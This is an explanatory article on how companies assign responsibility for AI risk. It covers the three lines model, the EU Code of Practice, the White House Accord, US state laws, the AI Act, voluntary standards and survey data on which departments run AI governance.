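# Who Is Responsible for AI Risk Inside Companies

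## What it means to hold responsibility for AI risk

AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. The harm may be modest and frequent, as when screening software unfairly rejects job applicants, or rare and very large, as when someone uses a model to help make a weapon or people lose control of a system. Companies that build or use AI usually divide the work of managing this risk among engineers, product managers, specialist teams, lawyers and auditors, rather than giving it all to one person. Most of these people rank below the chief executive and other senior officers.

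Five specialist functions come up often. A responsible-AI team sets and applies a company's rules on the fairness and transparency of its AI products and on other harms they may cause. Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules on how people may use a product, and respond to abuse. Frontier safety teams work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They study and test those models for severe risks. Compliance staff work out what the law requires and check that the company does it. Internal auditors examine whether the company's risk controls work and report their findings to the board.

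A person's job title doesn't reliably show what they can do about an AI risk. Schuett (2022) remarked in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that it is not always clear whether managing AI risk falls to researchers and engineers, to legal and compliance staff, or to a governance team. Part of the difficulty is that the word "responsible" is ambiguous.

### Four parts of responsibility

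Being responsible for a risk can mean having a duty to act on it, the power to decide what to do, the resources to do the work, or an obligation to answer for the result. A company can give each of these to a different person.

Suppose a software company is about to launch a model that ranks job applicants. Company policy requires a testing team to check every model for unfair rejections before launch, but the product manager sets the launch date. The full test takes three weeks, and the engineers deliver the model nine days before launch. After running part of the test, the head of testing tells the product manager that the model marks down applicants over fifty for one kind of job. The product manager still launches on time. A year later, a newspaper reports the rejections, and the chief executive asks the head of testing why nobody prevented them.

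The head of testing had the duty and answered for the result, but the product manager had the power to decide. A head of engineering, whom the policy does not mention, controlled the resources, which were staff and computing time.

The head of testing most obviously lacked a decision right, which is the recognised power to approve, delay or stop something rather than only advise on it. A decision right alone would not have been enough, because with four people and nine days, the head of testing would have had to block a launch with the testing only half done. The company could instead make the product manager the risk owner, the named person who must manage a particular risk and answer for the result. That would give duty, power and answerability to one person, but that person would also have the most to gain from launching on time.

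Banks showed the same split around the financial crisis of 2007–09. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) cites a European Commission paper that listed a lack of authority to curb risk-takers among the sector's risk management failings, which meant that people had a duty without the power to carry it out. Senior bankers had power, but the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA (2013), summarised a British parliamentary commission's finding that many of them had worked with very little personal accountability. When things went wrong, they claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions.

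### Levels and reporting lines

In a typical technology company, engineers and researchers build and test systems. Team leads and product managers direct their work, directors and vice-presidents run groups of teams, and executives such as the chief technology officer run divisions. The board of directors oversees the executives and can replace the chief executive, but its outside members work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

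A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's work, budget, pay and promotions. It matters because a person with a formal right to object can still depend for budget or promotion on a manager who would rather not hear the objection. If the testing team in the invented case reports to the product manager, it has to ask its own boss for every delay. If the company moves the team under the general counsel, the team's job description stays the same, but objecting puts its budget and promotions at less risk. The team may also learn about new products later than it did under the product manager.

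Schuett proposes that responsibility for AI risk should follow the ordinary management chain. At a large technology company, it would start with the manager in charge of each AI product. Where AI is only one component, such as the speech model in a voice assistant, it would start with whoever leads work on that component. At a research laboratory, it would start with the research lead of each project. Managers of broader areas would sit above them, with an executive in charge of products or research at the top. Schuett advises against splitting that executive role between several people, mainly because this can dilute responsibility. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) uses a simpler division, in which management teams set up the governance structure and development teams, from product managers to testers, build responsible practice into the product. This division assigns duties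 but does not settle whether a tester may hold up a release.

Concerns also have to reach managers, and some people's concerns get there more easily than others'. In interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), several practitioners said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. One had seen ethical problems but said that managers and the responsible-AI team had difficulty communicating. Interviewees said that having a way to escalate issues to management helped. A junior engineer, who may be the first to see a fault, presumably needs this more than a senior one does.

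### Central, embedded and hub-and-spoke teams

Companies can place risk specialists in one central team, inside the product teams, or in a small central team (the hub) that works with contacts in each business unit (the spokes). The guide *aiSTROM* (2021) describes these arrangements for AI teams in general, but companies face the same choice with risk specialists. Specialists who work closer to the product are less independent of it.

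A central team has its own head and budget and no product to ship. Some central teams have real power. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes technology and consulting firms whose central teams decide which AI ideas the company should pursue, staff the projects and oversee compliance. When practitioners in that study compared early ideas side by side, they often gave ethical risks precedence, and they rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds. The paper also cites earlier research in which project deadlines pushed ethical concerns aside. Timing may explain the difference, since dropping an idea wastes little work before anyone has built it.

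The weakness of a central team is its distance from the product. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that, in several organisations, group-level charters serve mainly as unenforceable points of reference. Developers were more likely to use resources built into the platforms where they already worked, which is a reason to put at least the tools, if not the people, close to the product.

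Specialists embedded in product teams sit in the design meetings and learn of problems while they are still easy to fix, but they usually report to the manager whose product they are checking. Banks have tried embedding risk staff on a large scale. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, dealers found that placing risk controllers inside trading units was costly and left those units top-heavy, and HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among the banks that revised their arrangements.

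Hub-and-spoke is the compromise, in which a hub with some independence writes common rules and contacts who know their own products apply them. *aiSTROM* names Amazon and Google as companies that used it successfully for AI and data analysis. For risk work, its strength depends on the contacts. If they do this work on top of another job, and their manager rewards only the other job, the hub has rules but few people to apply them.

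### The three lines model

The best-known scheme for dividing these roles developed largely in finance. Schuett traces its first explicit mention to around 2003, and it spread after the financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published its version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". It dropped "defense" from the name in 2020, after critics objected that businesses succeed by taking risks as well as by protecting against them. The current version, listed among the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is dated July 8, 2026. Protecht, which sells risk software, compared it with the 2020 model in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) and found no material change.

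The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity. They own its risks and design and operate the controls. Schuett places an AI company's product managers and research leads in this line. They might search databases of past incidents for things that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each would be, and retrain the model on selected data or restrict who can use it. They report how much risk remains to the board through the management chain.

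The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first line. They provide policies, templates, training and advice, and they need accurate information about what the product teams are doing. They also report on whether risk management is adequate. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, adds that the specialists should stay separate enough from operations to spot patterns and emerging risks. Schuett assigns this work to the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and to the legal and compliance team. Schuett places lawyers in the second line if they only write opinions, but in the first if they must ensure compliance themselves.

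The third line is internal audit. It provides assurance, which is independent evidence for the board that risk controls are adequate, and it may give advice if it makes no management decisions. For AI, Schuett suggests that auditors check the company's policies for loopholes, or hire outsiders to attack a model and see whether the other two lines missed anything. The auditors' independence depends on whom they report to. Under the 2020 text, the IIA expected the board to hire and fire the head of audit, approve the audit plan and its resources, and meet the head of audit without management present. Practice in North America broadly follows this. *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) reports from a survey of 373 heads of audit that most answer directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, though the manager they report to for administrative purposes varies widely.

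All three lines work at the same time, despite their numbering, and they do not always correspond to separate teams. In 2020 the IIA allowed one team, or even one person, to hold both first-line and second-line roles. It also stated that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", regardless of whom they report to, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions.

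In the invented case, the product manager is in the first line and the testing team is in the second. The team monitored and challenged the product manager, who made the decision, and an auditor might later have asked whether nine days was long enough. The company could have followed the three lines model and still launched the faulty product, because the model assigns roles without giving testers the power to stop a launch. A company that wants them to have that power has to grant it separately.

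The model is widely used outside the AI industry. In *Collaboration Without Compromise*, the IIA's report on a late-2025 survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals, 72% said their organisation used it to divide second-line from third-line roles. Schuett found no sign in public documents, as of 2022, that large technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted the model. The large companies had risk and audit teams, but these focused mostly on dangers to the business, such as lawsuits, and often neglected harm to society. The laboratories usually had no internal audit team, and Schuett wants them to set one up. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for a related division into four responsibilities.

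Schuett writes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid making them the second line, even though they look like a natural fit. If that is right, the people most readers would expect to hold responsibility for AI risk are somewhat outside the standard scheme for assigning it.

### Where the lines fail

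Schuett summarises four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified from the record of banks. People in the first line earn more by making profits than by reducing risk. People in the second line may sit too close to the profit-makers and take on their attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. Auditors are limited by their own knowledge and experience. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

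The boundaries between the lines also blur, and the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors noted that the British commission on banking standards had criticised banks for this. In the IIA's late-2025 survey, 32% of respondents said that their head of audit oversaw or had duties in at least one second-line function, most often company-wide risk management. Such an auditor cannot independently check that function, and the IIA asks for safeguards. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, doubts that the definitions still separate the lines. An information security team, for example, does first-line work when it operates controls and second-line work when it advises and challenges. Marks also asks what decision by a board or senior manager the model would change.

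Critics also complain that the model duplicates work, since three groups may examine the same risk at some expense. Schuett replies that clear roles can remove needless overlap, and that some overlap is worth the expense because it closes gaps. For catastrophic risks, Schuett thinks companies should err firmly on the side of too much coverage. The IIA survey mildly supports this, though most respondents were describing their own departments. When asked about the benefits of coordination between the second and third lines, 28% named better coverage of risks, 26% named less duplicated work, and 10% had seen no significant benefit.

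A harder objection is that each line may relax because the others exist. Schuett quotes critics who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Some respondents to the IIA warned of this habit, which they called "audit will catch it". Schuett grants that the shortcomings are real but does not think they discredit the model as a whole. Gaps often arise when two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. Writing down who does what, and having auditors look for what is missing, should expose some of these gaps. Schuett concedes that this works only with able and willing people. The reply seems strong where nobody knows who owns a risk, but it is weaker where a product manager knows who does and still counts on someone else to find the mistake.

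There is almost no evidence that might settle the dispute. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The closest work covered internal audit alone. For example, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but this doesn't show whether harm fell. Schuett's case for the model is, by Schuett's own account, mostly theoretical. Schuett also thinks the way a company sets up its three lines probably matters more than anything else about them.

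## What laws, codes and standards tell companies to assign

Since 2023, lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to specify some of how companies should assign responsibility for AI risk. One EU code describes which kind of executive should hold which job. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that use certain AI systems to assign suitable people to oversee them. Most of the other texts leave companies to design their own arrangements and document them.

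### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code to accompany the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

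In Commitment 8, companies that sign the chapter promise to define responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, give the people who hold them appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

The commitment divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Ownership corresponds to the first line and includes managing the response to any serious incident. Support and monitoring corresponds to the second line, and assurance to the third.

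A signatory must divide these responsibilities among five levels: the board in its supervisory role, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as outside auditors. The two assurance levels apply only "if available", and the company may divide the work to suit its structure and complexity. Many different organisation charts would satisfy this part of the commitment on its own.

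### The arrangement that counts as compliance

The chapter then describes one specific arrangement. A company that follows all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the duty to define responsibilities. A company may choose a different arrangement, but it would probably have to persuade the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, that it is adequate.

Under this arrangement, oversight goes to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executives who run the activities that create a risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, also own that risk. They assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, each of whom might oversee one field of research or one product. In a complex organisation, those managers may delegate further. This is close to Schuett's proposal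 that responsibility should follow the ordinary management chain.

At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice-president in charge of the safety framework, is responsible for support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments. Someone such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

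The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A chief scientist, for example, could not run both research and risk monitoring. Without this rule, a head of research could run the assessments of models they had promised to deliver, and a bad result would delay their own project. With it, people can report bad results to at least one senior manager whose own launch is not at stake.

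The rule restricts only what one executive may run. That executive and the head of research can still report to the same chief executive, who may badly want the product to ship, and the company can still tie the monitoring executive's pay to sales. Elsewhere the commitment mentions incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, but only as examples of what a healthy risk culture might include.

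The chapter also leaves some doubt about how senior these people must be. It places both the owners and the monitoring executive in the "management body in its executive function", and defines a management body as a corporate organ that a company appoints under national law. That definition suits European companies with a formal management board. In American companies, heads of research and vice-presidents seldom sit on the board of directors, so the chapter's examples make most sense if the phrase covers the senior executive team.

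Small and medium-sized companies face lighter requirements. One board member may take primary responsibility for oversight, and one person at executive level must handle support and monitoring. The ban on that person also running research is not repeated for these companies. The board can provide the assurance itself by periodically assessing the company's processes, so a start-up doesn't have to hire a chief audit executive. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and the same few people are more likely to both build and judge it.

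The commitment is unusually specific about resources. The management body must oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to everyone who holds one of the responsibilities. Such a duty would have helped the head of testing in the invented hiring case. Access to information would also ease the second line's dependence on the first, which Arndorfer and Minto found in banks. The chapter gives no amounts and requires only that resources be "appropriate" to the risk, so a company and its testers could easily disagree about how much is enough.

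The chapter gives examples of signs of a good risk culture: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys show that people are comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against whistleblowers.

Commitment 8 does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a model. Another part of the chapter bars signatories from going ahead unless they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, but Commitment 8 does not specify who decides this. A company could fully follow the arrangement it describes and still leave the final decision to the head of research or the chief executive.

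### What binds developers in the EU

The AI Act legally requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack, but it does not specify which executive must do any of this. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice or by other appropriate means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

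The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by demanding information, obtaining access to a model and ordering a recall. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The separation rule is therefore not law. The Commission could not penalise a developer merely because its head of research also monitored risk. The developer might have declined to sign the code, or signed it and chosen another way to divide responsibilities. But it would find it harder to show that its risk assessments were sound.

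The code does constrain signatories somewhat through the documents it requires. Each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework. Regulators can therefore compare the responsibilities a company assigned on paper with what it did. Outsiders get less information, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

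### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law that divides these roles. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

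The accord, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, sets out four layers of controls and audits. First, the company needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems. Second, an internal team must ensure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that someone fixes problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work and receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

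Most of this fits easily into the three lines. The first line operates the controls. The lines ultimately report to the board committee, and the external auditor adds further assurance.

The internal team is harder to place. It checks whether controls work, as internal auditors do, and the accord's reference to "internal and external auditors" suggests that its drafters had this team in mind. If so, the accord provides a third line but no second, and nobody has the specific job of challenging product teams while they are still making decisions. But the team must also see that problems get fixed, which is closer to second-line work. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the team's job as "to fix any issues" itself, which would mean that the team later checks its own repairs.

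The difference affects whom the team reports to, because a second-line team can work under an executive but internal auditors should not depend on one. Under the accord, the board committee receives reports from the internal auditors, but the accord does not specify who controls the team's budget. The accord also has no equivalent of the EU code's separation rule, so a company could place the team inside its research division.

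The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on some dates. According to the White House statement quoted by Reuters, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and to announce by then how it will introduce technical controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

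On this timetable, a company may have an auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord also lacks rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. National Law Review considers this the framework's main weakness, since the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord also has no rules on what the board committee must do with a serious finding.

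### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but requires less structure than the EU code describes. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, these companies must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among many other things, the framework must describe the "internal governance practices" the company uses to ensure that it carries out its own processes.

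The statute does not specify what a company's internal governance practices should be, so one company might describe a risk officer who can block a release, and another might describe a committee that meets twice a year to advise.

The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A company that wrote the EU code's separation rule into its Californian framework would in effect make that voluntary rule enforceable. The threat of penalties may also tempt companies to promise little. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any "material modification", with reasons, within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether moving a safety team to a different executive would count.

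SB 53 does not require an audit. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says that initial proposals would have required third-party audits. The law as passed requires a company's framework to cover its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. The company only has to explain its approach, so it could comply while relying very little on outsiders.

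New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, details of their internal governance, including incident response, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they must also review the framework at least once a year.

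New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents. To meet New York's deadline, a company will need to decide in advance who can judge whether an event qualifies. The company does not have to name that person in its published framework.

California asks companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The requirement is in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

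### Companies that sell or use high-risk AI

Most companies do not train frontier models, so the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems are more relevant to them. This legal category includes software for hiring and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. In the invented case, the software company is the provider of the hiring model, and the employers who use it are deployers.

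Article 17 requires a provider to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and other matters. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all of these. Resources are among these matters, so the invented company could no longer leave the head of engineering out of its policy. The Act does not prescribe particular posts. It lets smaller providers adopt simpler systems, and banks can meet most of the duty by following their existing governance rules.

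Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Of these laws, this duty comes closest to requiring companies to assign a particular individual below executive level. The word "authority" matters most. A recruiter who notices that the software marks down older applicants, but needs a director's permission to ignore its rankings, arguably does not have enough authority. The duty is still narrow. It covers the use of one system, leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, and does not make anyone responsible for the company's AI risk as a whole. A deployer must also suspend use and alert the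 provider and the authorities if it has reason to believe the system presents a serious enough risk, but the Act does not specify which employee can order the suspension.

Deployers that are public bodies, or that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the human oversight and the arrangements for internal governance and complaints if something goes wrong.

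The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states backed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how organisations that build or use AI can manage it. Companies adopt it by choice, often because an outside body can certify them and customers may ask for the certificate. The standard requires top management to assign responsibility and authority for the relevant roles and tell staff who holds them. Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that the company's AI management system meets the standard, and the same person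 or another responsible for reporting to top management on how that management system performs.

The standard's rules on risk come closer to assigning a decision right. Designated managers must approve the company's plan for treating AI risks and accept whatever risk remains. If the invented company had applied this rule to the hiring model, a manager would have had to formally accept the risk left by an unfinished test. That would not have prevented the launch, but it would have made it harder to ask the head of testing a year later why nobody stopped it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits by impartial people. Its annex includes a process for staff to report concerns, though a company may leave out annex controls if it justifies doing so.

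The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and there is no certificate for following it. Under its "Govern 2" category, which covers accountability, a company should document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk so that they are clear to everyone, and should train its staff and partners. Its executives should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

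Govern 2 also calls for teams and individuals who are "empowered" to manage risks, but it doesn't define what they should be able to do. The description could fit both an employee who is only allowed to send a memo and one who is allowed to halt a release. Elsewhere the framework recommends separating the people who verify and validate a model from those who build it. This resembles the EU code's separation rule, but it applies to working staff, while the EU rule applies to an executive.

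### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Which level must hold what | Named person required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Signatories that develop models with systemic risk; signing is voluntary | In the arrangement that counts as compliance: board committee oversees; research and product executives own; a separate executive monitors; head of audit or similar gives assurance | Specific post-holders, if the company uses that arrangement |
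| White House Accord | Six signatories, with no legal force | Internal team and external auditor check controls; independent board committee oversees | No |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Company describes its own governance and must follow it | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Company describes its own governance, including incident response | No |
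| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Independent auditor reviews the company each year from 2028 | An outside auditor |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems, on the delayed dates | Company sets out the duties of management and other staff | No particular post |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, on the delayed dates | People with competence, training and authority oversee each system | Yes, individuals for each system |
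| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Top management assigns roles; designated managers accept remaining risk | Role-holders, whom the company chooses |
| NIST Govern 2 | Nobody; voluntary guidance | Executives answer for risk decisions; company documents everyone's roles | No |

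## AI governance in companies that buy and use AI

Most companies that use AI buy it from someone else. A retailer buys a chatbot, an insurer buys software that reads claims, and many companies get AI through an update to a product they already had. These companies have no safety researchers, but somebody still has to decide which tools staff may use, check them before purchase and deal with what goes wrong. Companies usually call this work AI governance and tend to add it to an existing department.

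### Where the work sits

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* has the most detailed figures. The IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, published it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. In spring 2024, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, 77% of whom worked for organisations that were doing some AI governance.

The survey asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance and, separately, which functions had, or would soon have, additional responsibility. Respondents could give several answers to the second question. For each function, the figures for that question exclude organisations where that function already had primary responsibility.

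| Function | Primary responsibility | Additional responsibility | If this function leads, the top AI governance person most often reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% | General counsel (34%) |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% | General counsel (56%) |
| IT | 17% | 52% | Chief information officer (43%) |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% | Chief executive (24%) |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) |
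| Security | 5% | 53% | Chief information security officer (29%) |
| Risk management | 4% | 40% | Chief risk officer (36%) |

No function leads AI governance in even a quarter of organisations. Security and risk management seldom lead but often help. No respondent named human resources (HR) as the lead, although the law treats the use of AI in hiring as high-risk.

The IAPP found that 22% of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, misreported this figure as 67%. In the IAPP's data, 67% is the share of respondents with privacy-led AI governance who were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% of all respondents. A one-page IAPP summary prints "67%" beside a phrase about primary responsibility resting with privacy, which probably explains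 the mistake.

Even 22% may be too high for companies in general. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that its surveys reach privacy professionals, "which introduces a little bias". A company that leaves AI to its IT department and employs no privacy staff would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Casovan also said that companies have no consistent governance model yet.

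The figures are also more than two years old, and the shares for AI may well have changed since 2024, when the AI Act was only just becoming law. The IAPP's later reports cover broader subjects. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) drew on a survey of more than 600 people between April and June 2025, but it covered the governance of digital technology as a whole. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) covers risk similarly broadly.

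Most of this work happens below executive level. In the 2024 survey, the most senior person working on AI governance was a chief officer in 11% of organisations. Senior vice-presidents and directors were the most common, at 19% each, and in a fifth of organisations nobody above senior manager did the work. Across the whole sample, the most senior person reported to the general counsel in 23% of cases, the chief executive in 17% and the chief information officer in 14%. Reporting to the general counsel may encourage reviewers to think about the company's legal risk, which is narrower than the risk of harm to people.

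### Why an existing department gets the job

Sometimes a department ends up running AI governance because it was the first to raise the subject. IAPP gives the example of Randstad, a recruitment company whose legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that machine learning might create legal problems. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote AI principles in 2019. The legal and data protection department now runs AI governance, partly because the programme gradually moved away from IT after a chief technology officer left.

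Privacy departments also have procedures they can reuse. European data protection law had already led companies to assess risky uses of personal data, so a privacy team can add questions about AI to a form that business units know how to fill in. IBM, which both builds and uses AI, adapted its system for tracking privacy assessments and renamed its Chief Privacy Office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Mastercard's AI governance programme grew out of work its privacy and data strategy teams had done together on European data protection law. These accounts come from case studies of companies that agreed to take part, so they probably show the arrangement at its best.

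Limited budgets are another likely reason. Only 18% of respondents thought their AI governance budget was sufficient, and 64% did not. Where privacy or legal teams led AI governance, about two-thirds of organisations had a budget of less than $100,000, which in many countries would barely pay for one experienced specialist. The IAPP also suspects that some executives give the work to whichever department under their control is the easiest place to put it.

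In a survey by IAPP (2023), 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or expected to set one up within 12 months, but by spring 2024 very few had a stand-alone department. Both findings can be true, because a "dedicated function" might be two people in the privacy office.

Some companies add a committee drawn from several departments, and 39% of respondents to the 2024 survey had one for AI. These committees differ in how much they can decide. At Mastercard, a council of senior leaders reviews any use of AI that might be high-risk and advises the department concerned on how to reduce the risk. Randstad's steering committee, by contrast, makes key decisions about how the company uses AI.

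### What each department brings and misses

A privacy team knows where the company keeps personal data and already talks to most business units. It usually asks whether the company may use the data and how long it keeps them, so it can overlook harm that has little to do with privacy, such as a tool that gives engineers wrong measurements. It may also lack the staff to take on more work. ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, and that 47% of respondents considered technical roles understaffed, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. The survey reached more than 1,800 privacy professionals in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns* (2026). AI governance is often not the privacy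 team's only extra job. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond privacy.

Lawyers can interpret the rules and write protections into the contract with a supplier, but a supplier's promise to obey the law doesn't show whether the product works. Lawyers have the most influence just before the company signs, and after that they may hear nothing until a dispute begins.

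IT staff know what software the company runs and can switch it off. They are well placed to notice when a routine update adds an AI feature that nobody reviewed. They have less reason to know how a wrong answer affects a customer or job applicant, and their managers may judge them on how quickly they deliver new tools.

Security teams have experience questioning suppliers and controlling who can see what. They also learn about AI early, because much of it starts with small requests. Gu, in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, writes from experience as a security chief at the healthcare company Haleon that AI usually enters a company through a practical request, such as a sales team wanting to summarise customer feedback. The request soon raises the question of what data employees will put into the tool. But securing a tool doesn't ensure that its decisions are sound,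 and a secure tool can still reject people it should accept.

Risk managers can compare an AI tool's risks with the company's other risks and report them to the board through existing channels. But they depend on other departments to tell them the tool exists. Many also lack the skill to examine a model, though banks often have separate teams for that.

IAPP concludes that privacy or ethics and compliance teams are better suited to lead AI governance, and that IT is poorly suited to it. It bases this on confidence in complying with the AI Act, which was 74% where ethics and compliance led, 67% where privacy led and 36% where IT led. This evidence is weak because it measures only how people feel about one law, and many respondents were privacy professionals judging an arrangement that put privacy in charge. Organisations where ethics and compliance led were also much larger, averaging 43,460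 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample, and larger organisations tend to have bigger budgets. Those where IT led were less likely to use AI, so they had less reason to prepare for the Act.

### Departments that would rather not own it

The survey figures show who is formally responsible, but interviews give a less orderly picture. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own contacts. All 15 worked for organisations that had built AI into their core business, ranging in size from a few dozen employees to more than 100,000.

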